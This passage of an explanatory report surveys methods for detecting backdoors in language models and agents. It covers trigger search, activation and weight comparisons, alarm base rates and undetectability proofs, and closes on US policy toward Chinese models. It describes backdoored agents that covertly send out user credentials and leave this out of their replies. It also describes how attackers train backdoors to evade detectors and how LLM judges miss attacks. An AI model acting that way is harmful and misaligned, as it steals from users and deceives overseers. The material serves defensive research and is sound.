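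A simple look-up did better. It tried about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, on roughly 150 prompts each, and ranked them by how often the bad behaviour appeared. The true trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17.

However, the researchers had added the true trigger to the list of candidates, and they tried every candidate in the position where they had trained the trigger to work. The result shows that a defender can recognise a trigger that is already on the list, but not that the defender would have thought to include it. Testing every one-token trigger in a vocabulary is feasible. But the same 24,000 tokens make 576 million ordered pairs, so testing every two-token trigger on 150 prompts would take over 86 billion runs.

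Even a first-place ranking sometimes meant little. In one model that classified prompts as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens also made it call harmful prompts safe, so any of them would have looked like a trigger. In another model, the real trigger ranked 345th. The look-up failed in some cases because the backdoor itself barely worked. For example, the strongest attempt to make OLMo 3 7B's tone negative succeeded only 5% of the time.

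Having so many jailbreaks may be suspicious in itself, as Hughes and colleagues suggest, if the model comes straight from a careful developer. But harmless fine-tuning can badly weaken a model's refusals, which would make many fine-tuned models without backdoors look suspicious too.

They had more success in separating triggers from jailbreaks by looking at the model's internal calculations. They measured how strongly small changes in the input altered the way the weights produced a refusal (or whichever behaviour was at issue). Call this $\sigma_1$. For a candidate $c$ they computed

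$$\rho(c)=\frac{\sigma_1(\text{prompt with }c)}{\sigma_1(\text{prompt alone})}.$$

A planted trigger bypasses the usual mechanism, so $\rho$ falls, whereas most jailbreaks leave it higher. Selecting only candidates with $\rho$ of at most 0.80 removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. The paper describes its method with a stricter cut-off of 0.70, so the 0.80 cut-off needs testing on new models before anyone relies on it.

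Triggers based on meaning were less precise than their makers intended. A backdoor trained on ways of referring to one American president also responded to the names of two others, in up to 97% of cases. A defender might therefore find such a backdoor by guessing something close to its trigger.

### Comparing a suspect with a clean model

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, September 2026) uses the same imprecision. The method needs a second model that the defender believes is clean, preferably from the same family. The defender fine-tunes this second model on thousands of ordinary prompts to imitate the suspect's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it reads. The second model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor, because ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger.

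They then give both models a wide range of other prompts and measure how far their activations still differ. With $h_\ell$ for the activations at layer $\ell$, one version of the score for a prompt $x$ is

$$s(x)=\sum_{\ell}\big\lVert h_\ell^{\text{clean}}(x)-h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big\rVert.$$

Topics with high scores are where the suspect may be doing something unusual.

One backdoor made a model quote Voldemort if the user seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. Out of 518 groups of test prompts, the one that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average, although those prompts didn't set off the backdoor. A more worrying backdoor made the model turn romantic when a user was in distress. The highest scores went to prompts about a parent's death, a serious diagnosis in the family and money troubles, so a person reading the list could have guessed what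 to test next.

The method gave a signal for all eight backdoored models that Haselhorst and colleagues tried. It could not point to the trigger in two of them, because the trigger was a meaningless string with no related topics. It still gave high scores to requests for help with bombs and cyberattacks, which suggested that someone had interfered with the model's refusals. The signal was much weaker when the clean model came from another family.

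Haselhorst and colleagues also tried the method on Qwen 2.5 7B, a released Chinese model. Politically sensitive Chinese topics ranked first on one of their two measures. A similar comparison of two Llama 2 models showed no such effect, but they are careful not to call these results evidence of intent.

The method only ranks topics, and even a model without a backdoor has ten highest-scoring topics, so somebody has to decide whether they look suspicious. The study gives no false-alarm rate for that decision. Another limitation is that the researchers deliberately included a few topics close to the triggers, because they expected any large collection of prompts to contain such topics.

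Haselhorst and colleagues also tested the idea behind Microsoft's first step. They let the Harry Potter model write freely 512 times, and only one output related to the backdoor. This was only a partial test of Microsoft's scanner, because they used one setting instead of 510. The trigger was also a topic with no fixed wording, so there might have been no repeated fragment to find. The result still suggests that getting a model to recite its training data works poorly for triggers of this kind. When they scored the 512 outputs with their own method, the relevant one ranked second, so the two approaches might work well together.

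An attacker who knows about the method can train the backdoored model to keep its activations close to those of the clean one. In the Harry Potter test, this always weakened the backdoor. But in the mildest version, the backdoor still worked 48% of the time, and the telltale topic dropped from 1st to 31st out of 518. Haselhorst and colleagues take this as a sign that evading detection weakens the backdoor, but an attacker who can try repeatedly might accept a less reliable one.

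A method from November 2026 doesn't run the suspect model at all. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026), the defender has the suspect, the base model it came from, and a handful of clean models fine-tuned from the same base. Subtracting a clean fine-tuned model from the suspect gives a change $\Delta W$ for each matrix of weights. For every token $k$ in the vocabulary, the method computes

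$$\sigma(k)=\lVert \Delta W\,x[k]\rVert,$$

where $x[k]$ is the base model's internal representation of that token. A large value means that the change strongly affects how the model reads this token.

These raw values are nearly useless, because fine-tuning tends to affect the same tokens whatever the data. Two unrelated clean models gave values with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token with its own average $\mu(k)$ and standard deviation $s(k)$ across the clean models:

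$$z(k)=\frac{\sigma(k)-\mu(k)}{s(k)}.$$

The method repeats this for several early layers and returns the token with the highest $z$, ignoring punctuation and very short fragments. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, that token was part of the real trigger. Luck can't explain these matches, since one of the two model families tested has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens.

However, the models were small by current standards, with at most about 500 million weights. Khilar cites another detector based on weights alone whose AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on those with 7 billion, the same decline Reese and colleagues reported. The subtraction also finds only what the fine-tuning added, so it might help a retailer check a stranger's fine-tuned version of a base model the retailer trusts, but not the base model itself.

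Khilar also tried to defeat the method. Leaving the early layers untouched during poisoning only partly worked, but adding the detection score to the training objective as a penalty made the method fail on both backdoors tested. The backdoors still worked every time, and the models were as accurate as before. In every case, the trigger was still the top token in some part of the network, so a scanner that listed several candidates might have caught it, probably with more false alarms.

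### Probes that need the trigger first

Other researchers look for the trigger in the model's activations as it runs. A *probe* is a small test that predicts from those activations whether the backdoor is active. Many recent probes use a *sparse autoencoder*, which splits the activations into thousands of *features*, only a few of which are active at once. Some features correspond to a recognisable idea, such as fruit or legal language.

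Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, studied Gaperon, a family of French and English models trained with harmless triggers that switch the output from English to another language. In models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, single features could distinguish triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. Many of these features did not control the behaviour, since switching them off rarely stopped the change of language. In the larger model, switching off a different set of features cut the rate of French answers by up to 79 percentage points.

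Antoun and colleagues found such features by comparing triggered prompts with ordinary ones, which required knowing the trigger already. Bullwinkel and colleagues raise this objection to probes in general. A buyer who had prompts that set off the backdoor would have little need for a scanner to discover it.

The same problem applies to *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026), which compares a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. In a model with 360 million weights, the best feature never responded to a harmless input and caught 25% of the triggered ones. This was the highest share the measure allowed, because Kumar counted a feature as active only on the top 5% of the 2,500 test inputs, or 125 inputs, while 500 inputs contained the trigger. It is unknown how many the feature would catch at a lower threshold.

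Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known bad action to an unknown trigger. They succeeded with simple backdoors, such as a model that gave a fixed refusal whenever fruit came up. In one blind trial, one researcher built the model and another identified the trigger knowing only the response. The methods failed in more realistic cases. One model had learned from invented documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas, and the researchers could not work back from the warning about bananas to peanuts.

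### How many alarms would be real?

Suppose a model hub runs Microsoft's scanner on 100,000 models, 100 of which have a backdoor. At a detection rate of 87.8%, the scanner finds about 88 of them. If it also flags 1% of the 99,900 clean models, it raises 999 false alarms, so only about 8% of its 1,087 alarms are real.

In general, if a share $p$ of models has a backdoor, the detection rate is $d$ and the false-positive rate is $f$, then

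$$P(\text{backdoor}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{pd}{pd+(1-p)f}.$$

With $p=0.001$, $d=0.878$ and $f=0.01$, the share of alarms that are real is 8.1%. The false-positive rate matters most. Cutting it to 0.1% would raise that share to 47%, while a perfect detection rate would raise it only to 9%.

The 1% false-positive rate is an assumption, and the true rate could be far higher. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw no false alarms among 13 clean models. But if a scanner wrongly flags a share $f$ of clean models, the chance that all 13 pass is $(1-f)^{13}$. For $f=0.21$ this is about 5%, so at the usual 95% confidence level the result is compatible with a false-positive rate of nearly 21%. At that rate, only about one alarm in 240 would be real. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 clean models with no false alarms.

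Those clean models would also have to resemble the ones that people upload. Khilar's method at first flagged two of six clean models because they were trained with a smaller learning rate than the models it compared them with. After it was corrected for the size of the changes made by training, it flagged none. A hub contains models that thousands of people have trained differently, and a scanner tested on one laboratory's models could easily misjudge them.

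The detection rate is uncertain too. Finding 36 of 41 backdoored models is compatible with a true rate of about 74% to 95%, even if the models were independent tests. They weren't really independent, because they all had the same trigger and hidden behaviour.

The figure of one in 1,000 is also a guess, since nobody knows how common backdoors are. A buyer may have reasons to choose a different figure for a particular model. If the retailer thinks an unsigned model from an unknown account has a 10% chance of being malicious, the same alarm would be right about 91% of the time. Scanning is therefore most informative about models that already look doubtful.

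A false alarm also takes less work to rule out if the scanner returns a candidate trigger. The retailer's engineer can run the agent on 50 old emails with and without the phrase and compare the results, which might take an afternoon. A weight analysis that gives only a score provides no phrase to test. Even if the phrase changes the agent's behaviour, it may not be a backdoor trigger, since the *ToxScreen* results show that many such strings are ordinary jailbreaks.

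### Backdoors built for the test

In all these studies, researchers or their colleagues planted the backdoors for the scanners to find. They had little choice, because measuring a detection rate requires knowing which models are backdoored, and no one has confirmed a malicious backdoor in a widely used model. But planted backdoors may be easier to find than an attacker's. The table shows how much of the fine-tuning data each group poisoned in the models it prepared itself.

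| Study | Poisoned share of fine-tuning data | Model size (weights) |
|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | 50% | 270 million to 14 billion |
| Kumar | 40% | 360 million |
| Khilar | 12.5% | about 350 to 500 million |
| Hughes and colleagues | 1–10%, mostly 10% | 1 to 70 billion |
| Haselhorst and colleagues | about 5% | 7 billion |

By comparison, Boisvert and colleagues produced a reliable backdoor with 100 poisoned traces, about 2.4% of their data. The difference could matter a great deal for Microsoft's scanner, which depends on the model having memorised the poisoned data. Its test models for the repeated sentence were each trained on about 1,300 examples containing the trigger. A model that had seen only 100 might recite the trigger much less often, but nobody seems to have tested this.

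Researchers also tend to leave backdoors that don't work well out of their tests, as NIST did, although real attacks may be unreliable. For example, the pretraining data for Apertus includes 50 conversations, each repeated twice, meant to make the model answer in German after a trigger. Antoun and colleagues found in preliminary tests that the released models did not respond reliably to the trigger. There may have been too few poisoned conversations, since the gibberish attack that Souly and colleagues tested also failed with 100 documents.

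None of the studies tested the backdoor that would most worry the furniture retailer, one that makes a language-model agent leak data through a tool call. Reese and colleagues list agents among the areas that TrojAI did not cover, along with reasoning models and models with more than 7 billion weights. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that others could adapt their final test to other behaviours. A version for agents might count calls that send data to unfamiliar addresses. The first step would probably need changing too. It prompts the model to write a user's message, where their planted triggers always were, but an agent could encounter its trigger in a web page or a tool's output.

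## What can a builder do when no test rules a backdoor out?

Suppose the furniture retailer's engineer has verified the model's signature, and a scanner has found nothing. The engineer then runs the finished agent on 10,000 customer emails, and it handles every one correctly. The engineer can calculate how much this result establishes.

### What 10,000 clean tests establish

If the agent misbehaves on a share $p$ of emails, the chance that it gets $n$ in a row right is $(1-p)^n$. That chance falls to 5% when

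$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

After $n$ tests without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below $3/n$, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. For 10,000 tests, that limit is 0.03%, so an agent that answers 2,000 emails a day could still fail about four times a week. Showing that it fails less than once in a million emails would take three million tests without a failure.

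The rule assumes that the tested emails and future ones are drawn at random from the same pool. That is reasonable for accidental faults but not for attacks, because an attacker can send an email unlike any the retailer tested. For emails that contain the trigger, the failure rate could still be 100%.

Tests can also miss a backdoor because they all share a condition that nobody thought to vary. If the retailer tests all 10,000 emails in one week, it could miss a backdoor that activates only on dates outside that week.

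### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that for some models no practical test can rule out a backdoor, even if the test also examines the weights. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loan applications. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can work out how to get any application approved by changing it very slightly, for example in the last digits of the amount.

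If the bank can only submit applications and read the decisions (*black-box* access), the company can plant such a backdoor in any model that sorts inputs into categories (a classifier). Without the key, the bank cannot feasibly find even one application on which the backdoored and clean models differ. The proof assumes only that secure digital signatures exist, which model signing already depends on.

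With *white-box* access, the bank also has the weights and the training data. In this case, the proof covers only two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer. It also assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any practical computer to solve. For random Fourier features, these are lattice problems, which cryptographers also use to build encryption meant to withstand quantum computers.

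In the white-box case, the company can use the agreed data and training method and tamper only with the random numbers used in training. A proof that it trained on the right data would therefore not reveal the backdoor unless the proof also covered the random numbers. The method of Choi and colleagues partly covers them, since it calculates the starting weights from the data. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply the random numbers, but add that this helps only if the customer is renting computing power. A company hired for its expertise is much harder to check, because there is no agreed training method to check it against.

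### How far the proof applies to language models

The two simple models have little in common with a language model. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the white-box result to language models using *indistinguishability obfuscation*, a cryptographic technique that scrambles a program to hide how it works without changing what it does. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), such constructions remain far from practical, and even the clean models that the backdoored ones are compared with have to contain scrambled programs. Ordinary open-weight models aren't built that way, so the result doesn't show that anyone could hide an undetectable backdoor in one.

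Attackers who rely on poisoned data also face a limit, which Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, derives from a simple argument. Let $S$ be a set of training examples, each of which shows whether an input $x$ is a trigger. The attacker trains a model on $S$, and $B$ checks whether the hidden behaviour occurs. Then

$$h_S(x)=B(\text{Train}(S),\,x)$$

is itself a rule for recognising triggers. A defender with a similar set of examples could run the same training and get a rule just as good. If a secret rule is too hard for anyone to learn from examples, the attacker can't teach it to the model through examples either.

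Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In one version, a list was a trigger if the number in a secret position was large enough. After training on 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models told triggers from other lists with 86–94% accuracy, compared with 85–93% for the defender's models. In the other version, the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret multipliers. Both the attacker's and the defender's models were then no better than guessing on new lists, although the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples.

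This result is less useful to the retailer than it sounds, because the defender starts with thousands of inputs already labelled as triggers or not, and the retailer has none. Kaneko also tried a defender that had to search the model for likely triggers. It usually succeeded when the trigger combined up to eight pieces of text, but became unreliable at nine. The search also used the exact hidden response, which the retailer wouldn't know. The result also doesn't cover a publisher who edits the weights directly.

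No one has shown that a backdoor in a practical language model can be undetectable in the strict sense. This is only limited reassurance, because ordinary backdoors that use no cryptography already get past many scanners.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

If detection can fail, a builder might try to make a backdoor harmless without knowing whether it is there. The 2022 paper discusses two ways to do this. One is to train the model a little more, but some of the paper's backdoors can survive that. The other is to add random noise to each input to try to disrupt the attacker's small change. This works only if the builder knows roughly how large the change is, and an attacker who expects the noise can prepare for it.

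Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare a better approach to washing your hands, which removes germs that you can't see and does no harm if there were none. They illustrate it with a program that does addition on a clock-like scale, where the count returns to zero after reaching some number. The program gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs. To add $x$ and $y$ safely, the user picks a random number $u$ and asks the program for three easier-to-trust results:

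$$x+y=(x+u)+(y-u).$$

In arithmetic modulo 100, for example, the user could choose $u=40$ and find $17+25$ by asking for $17+40=57$, then $25-40=85$, then $57+85=42$. Each question looks random, so the chance that all three answers are right is about 61%. Repeating this with new values of $u$ and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. An attacker who had corrupted the answer to $17+25$ would gain almost nothing, because the user rarely asks that question directly.

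The trick relies on the structure of addition, which lets the user rebuild one answer from the answers to other, random questions. The researchers proved similar results where the correct answers are close to certain simple mathematical functions, including linear functions, polynomials and shallow decision trees. They call their work preliminary evidence that such methods could protect real models. Nobody knows how to rebuild the right reply to an angry customer from replies to other, random emails, so the retailer can't use this method yet. The retailer can still limit what a backdoored agent can do, which also doesn't require detecting the backdoor.

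### Agents that steal and keep quiet

An ordinary backdoored agent may reveal little, as a 2026 experiment shows. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion weights, to carry out software tasks by issuing shell commands. They used 3,181 conversations, each in a clean and a poisoned copy. The poisoned copy had a system date in a chosen year and one extra tool call that sent the user's credentials to outside storage.

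They trained each model in three ways, one with examples alone and two with added reinforcement learning. All six agents made the malicious call on at least 99.6% of requests dated in the chosen year, usually alongside the call the user had asked for. None of the agents' replies mentioned the malicious call at the standard setting.

The researchers did not intend to train the models to leave the upload out of their replies. They inserted a call into each poisoned conversation but left the original reply unchanged, so the models learned from thousands of replies that didn't mention the call. Before this training, the 4- and 8-billion-weight models mentioned the upload in over 90% of their replies when given the same call and its result. A user who reads an agent's summary instead of its log would not notice the theft.

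The agents also did about as well as clean ones on 18 standard benchmarks. The larger model's average score stayed within a point of the original's. The smaller poisoned models scored about 6 points below the original, but so did a *benign twin*, a model the researchers trained the same way but only on the clean copies. A builder who noticed the drop would reasonably have blamed fine-tuning.

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda and colleagues varied the amount of clean and poisoned data in 161 training runs on the smaller model. The backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and it became common from about 1,000. Boisvert and colleagues needed only 100 on τ-Bench. That might be because they retrained all the weights, whereas Pallakonda's team trained adapters. The trigger might also explain it, because Boisvert's team used a passage of text, which is a stronger cue than the year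 in the system date used in *SilentCall*.

Training loss did not reveal how well the backdoor worked. Four runs on identical data finished with almost the same loss, but their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. However, when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most of the successful backdoors also activated on ordinary requests, which exposed the attack.

### Four checks and the access they need

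Pallakonda and colleagues tried four ways to detect the backdoors in their own agents. The table lists them by how much access they require, from least to most, except for the benchmarks, which failed.

| Check | What the tester needs | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring tool calls | The agent's tool calls and conversations | Caught every malicious call, with 1.73% false positives | All the malicious calls were the same |
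| Sampling at high temperature | The weights, and a way to recognise a bad call | Flagged all six poisoned models and no clean one | The testers knew which call to look for |
| Auditing the weights | The base model, the training recipe and a benign twin | Poisoned models had moved further from the base | Only one twin for each model size |
| Alignment benchmarks | The benchmarks and a benign twin | Could not separate poisoned from clean | They measure average behaviour |

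The monitor works in two stages. A small classifier takes about 4 milliseconds to mark each call as safe, warning or critical. A language model then reads the conversation and judges whether the user's request justifies the critical calls. The classifier alone caught every malicious call but flagged 16.35% of the legitimate ones. Adding a judge with 2 billion weights reduced this to 1.73%. Using OpenAI's GPT-5 nano instead reduced it to 0.67% but took much longer.

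A weak judge can make the monitor worse. One with 0.8 billion weights overruled the classifier on two malicious calls because the users in those conversations were asking about cloud storage credentials. Performance also fell, to 73% detection and 29% false positives, in an early trial where the researchers allowed some randomness in the judges' word choice.

The perfect detection rate is much less impressive than it looks, because the 3,181 malicious calls in the test were copies of a single command in different conversations. Pallakonda and colleagues therefore give no margin of error. That command was not in the classifier's training data, but the data did label credential theft as critical, so the classifier had learned to recognise this kind of attack.

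Attackers can choose less obvious calls. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026), backdoored agents hid stolen information in what looked like routine web searches. The study's filters checked the text a search returned but not the outgoing request, so they couldn't detect the leak. Nobody has tested whether the *SilentCall* monitor would detect it.

### Looking for leaks at high temperature

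A language model gives every possible next token $i$ a score $z_i$ and then chooses at random, with probabilities

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

The *temperature* $T$ controls how often a model picks unlikely tokens. If one token scores 7 points below another, the model picks it about once for every 1,100 times it picks the higher-scoring one at $T=1$, but once for every 33 times at $T=2$. Raising the temperature may therefore bring out a hidden action even without its trigger.

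At $T=2$, the poisoned agents made the malicious call on 2–4% of ordinary requests. The benign twins never made it in 12,000 trials, so by the rule of three their true rate is below 0.025%. The probe can be run without knowing the trigger, but the researchers recognised the call by searching for text they had planted. The retailer would have to use a monitor instead. If the monitor wrongly flags 1.73% of legitimate calls, those false alarms could easily hide a signal of 2–4%, particularly as agents make more mistakes of all kinds at high temperature.

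Even at the standard setting, five of the six agents made the malicious call on 2 to 6 of 1,000 ordinary requests. If the retailer had bought one of those five, a test of 10,000 similar requests would very probably have exposed the backdoor, provided that someone inspected the tool calls as well as the replies. The sixth agent made no such call in 1,000 requests, which is consistent with a rate of up to 0.3%.

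### Comparing the weights with a benign twin

Fine-tuning always changes a model's weights, so the audit checks whether a suspect has changed more than a benign twin. For each block of weights, it computes

$$D=\max_x\big|F_{\text{suspect}}(x)-F_{\text{base}}(x)\big|,$$

where $F(x)$ is the share of the weights that are no larger than $x$. The largest value of $D$ was 2.2 times as high for the smaller poisoned model as for its twin, and 1.46 times as high for the larger one.

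Part of this gap came from longer training, since the poisoned models had twice as much data. After the same number of training steps, the ratio for the larger model was only 1.25, below the researchers' threshold of 1.3. A comparison of internal activity still separated that model from its twin. But with only one twin of each size, no one can tell how much two clean models would normally differ.

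The tester also needs the suspect model's training recipe and suitable clean data. The publisher of a backdoored model could lie about the recipe, and Pallakonda and colleagues have not tested how much a wrong recipe would matter. A retailer that does its own fine-tuning knows the recipe. It could use it to train one model on traces from its own staff and another on the vendor's traces, then compare the two, though harmless differences between the datasets might also change the weights.

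The alignment benchmarks failed to detect the backdoors because they contained almost no triggers. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, the larger poisoned model scored within 0.3 points of its twin. On XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless requests, both poisoned models did better than their twins.

### Language models as judges

The second stage of the *SilentCall* monitor relies on a language model's judgement, and an earlier experiment gives reason for caution. Boisvert and colleagues asked three GPT-5 models to judge the actions of their backdoored agents. The table gives each judge's detection rate, then its false-positive rate, in per cent.

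| Judge | WebArena | τ-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 89.1 / 0.0 | 87.5 / 59.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 100.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 89.2 |
| GPT-5 | 29.1 / 0.0 | 23.1 / 34.3 |

GPT-5 mini was a perfect judge on website tasks. On customer service tasks, which are much closer to the retailer's, it missed every attack and flagged 89% of the harmless cases. GPT-5 nano found most of the customer service attacks but would have interrupted more than half of the legitimate work. The largest of the three models was a poor judge on both benchmarks, so paying for a larger model doesn't guarantee a better judge.

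Boisvert and colleagues attribute the difference between benchmarks to context, because a judge has to understand the whole task to tell a leak from a legitimate call. This is probably part of the explanation, but their instructions to the judges also differed. The WebArena instructions listed attempts to send data out as something to look for, and the τ-Bench instructions did not. The *SilentCall* judges did well with instructions that named outside destinations and credentials as warning signs. A builder should therefore tell a judge exactly which actions would be harmful, although this gives less protection against actions the builder hasn't thought of.

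General-purpose guardrails did even worse. When either of two guardrails checked what the agents read and did, the most heavily poisoned agents still leaked data on every triggered task in τ-Bench and on about 94% or more of triggered tasks in WebArena.

### A plan for one customer-service agent

The retailer can now decide what to do about its own agent, which looks up orders, pays refunds and sends email. Matsuoka provides a useful starting point by listing what a backdoor needs in order to leak data:

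$$\text{secret}\wedge\text{trigger}\wedge\text{authority}\wedge\text{way out}\wedge\text{receiver}.$$

The leak can happen only if the agent has access to a secret, the trigger appears, the agent is able to act, the data has a way out, and someone is there to receive it. The retailer can't control the trigger or the receiver, but it can do a lot to limit the other three.

**Narrow permissions** come first because they limit the damage from a backdoor that every test has missed. The order tool should return only the orders of the customer whose message the agent is answering. The refund tool should pay only to the original card, once per order, and never more than the purchase price. The retailer might also require a person to approve refunds above $200 and set a daily limit of $3,000. Ordinary code outside the model has to enforce these limits because, as Matsuoka points out, a list of permissions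 gives no protection if the model itself interprets it.

A triggered agent could still pay up to $3,000 a day in false refunds until somebody noticed. Someone who impersonated a customer could also get that customer's details. The agent should have no access to backups, so that the retailer can restore any orders the agent damages.

**Blocking outbound connections** removes the outbound route that the *SilentCall* agents used. The retailer's agent doesn't need a shell or the open web, so the network can block every connection except those to the retailer's own systems. The mail tool can send only to the address on the order. If the retailer later adds web search, the leak that Zhang and Pei demonstrated becomes possible again. They propose, but did not test, restricting such tools to approved sites, checking requests for long unreadable strings, and preventing an agent from reading private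 data and contacting the outside world in the same task.

The retailer can't block the agent's replies to customers, so a backdoored agent could use them to leak data. If the attacker is a customer, only the limit on the order tool keeps other people's details out of the reply. The agent could also send honest customers a link to a fraudulent payment page. The mail tool can remove links to unfamiliar sites, but no permission will stop the agent from falsely telling a customer that a sofa can't be returned.

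**Monitoring** can catch some of the harmful actions that permissions allow. Simple rules should handle as many checks as possible, since a program can check whether an address matches an order without using a language model. A judge can then review less clear-cut cases, such as a refund that nobody asked for. If the agent handles 2,000 emails a day with three calls each, a false-positive rate of 1.73% would produce about 104 false alarms a day. Staff who see that many may start approving flagged calls without looking at them.

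**Tests in the agent's own setting** should use the complete agent, with the same chat template, compressed weights and tools as the deployed version, but with invented customers in a copy of the order database. Matsuoka notes that testing a model in a chat window can't certify it inside a different system. For example, Boisvert and colleagues planted a backdoor in retail tasks and then tested the agents on airline tasks. In a model with 3 billion weights, the attack success rate fell from 47% to 1%, so someone who tested only the airline tasks would have seen almost no sign of the backdoor. In a model with 7 billion weights, the rate fell only from 99.7% to 82%.

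The engineer should record every tool call and vary whatever the agent can see, including the date, the language, the customer's location and the text that tools return. Setting the clock forward a few years takes minutes and would have exposed the *SilentCall* agents. But there are too many possible cues for the engineer to try them all.

**Retesting after each change** is necessary because the rule of three applies only to the version that passed. Retraining, swapping the adapter, changing the compression method and editing the template all count as changes. Hashes of the weights, template and settings will show whether any of them has changed. After a small change, the retailer might run 1,000 tests instead of 10,000 and accept a limit of 0.3%, then run the full set before a major release.

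Some triggers don't depend on any change by the retailer. The *SilentCall* agents began stealing credentials when the calendar reached a certain year, although their weights, tools and instructions hadn't changed. The permissions and the monitor therefore have to stay in force between tests, however many the agent has passed.

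## Who should verify models, and should country of origin count?

The furniture retailer can limit what its agent can do, but it can't afford most of the checks on the base model. It could rely on someone else to do them, or it could avoid developers it has reason to distrust. In the United States, the debate over whom to distrust is mostly about China.

### What the House committees reported

On 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a report by their two Republican chairmen. It examines how American companies such as Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere use Chinese open-weight models.

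Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The furniture retailer plans to do the same on a far smaller scale. The food delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, developed its Composer 2 model from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

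Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none of them. Sales figures are therefore a poor measure of how widely companies use these models. The committees' best measure is downloads from the leading site for open models, where Chinese models made up 41% of the total over the preceding year. This isn't a market share, because many people download a model and never put it into service. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), which covers roughly the first 20 of the report's 50 pages, found no allegation in those pages that any of the three companies had broken the law.

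Four of the report's five findings are about how widely companies use Chinese models, why they choose them, the copying of American models, and Beijing's strategy. The fifth is a warning that the models' behaviour and security "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". The warning is correct, but it applies equally to a backdoored American model.

The evidence for this finding includes the studies of insecure code, which don't establish that anyone intended the flaws. It also includes an assessment that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu can build complete cyberattack tools by itself. For an estimated $4,400, someone could cut the model's refusal rate for harmful requests from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. That endangers anyone criminals use the model to attack, but it doesn't give a reason to think the model would work against a company that used it.

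According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the chairmen's 12 recommendations include an American open-weight programme, a standard for recording where models come from, an AI bill of materials and systematic testing of Chinese models. The chairmen would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, but these bans would not stop Airbnb from using Qwen to answer its guests.

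### The case for restricting models by origin

Senator Tom Cotton made the main argument for restriction in a letter to the commerce secretary, writing that backdoors may be embedded in Chinese models and that "auditing produces limited assurances" (quoted in Semafor's *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors*).

The developer's identity matters more when searches for backdoors are unreliable. Suppose a buyer estimates a 1 in 100 chance of a backdoor in one developer's model and a 1 in 1,000 chance in another's. If a search that catches only one backdoor in ten finds nothing in either model, those estimates barely change, so the decision depends on what the buyer already believed about the two developers. If a search that catches 99% of backdoors found nothing, both risks would be tiny and the developers' identities would matter much less.

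There are reasons to start by assuming different levels of risk for models from different countries. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to support the state's intelligence work, and an American customer would struggle to sue a Chinese developer or have its staff prosecuted. Waiting could also be expensive, since companies build more products on a model every year. Companies are also unlikely to hold back on their own. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies told Smalley that they ignore security "in pursuit of a lower front end cost".

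These odds are guesses. Nobody has publicly confirmed a deliberate backdoor in a widely used model from any country, so there is no record for estimating how the risk differs between countries. The reasoning also depends on who is buying. A ministry in Brazil might decide to distrust American developers, whose government can also make secret demands.

An origin rule also doesn't stop outsiders from tampering with training data. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents, and anyone can put documents on the web for an American developer to collect. Townsend (2026), in *Think You’ve Eliminated Chinese AI?*, also reports research by the network company Cisco showing that a country-of-origin label can hide the earlier models a product depends on and the behaviour it inherited from them.

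Restricting Chinese models would also cost money. Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026) quotes industry experts who call the inquiry political and warn that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. The newspaper is run by the Chinese state and has an obvious interest, but the committees largely concede the point about cost, having found that the United States lacks an open-weight alternative at the price and performance companies want.

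### How far the Huawei comparison holds

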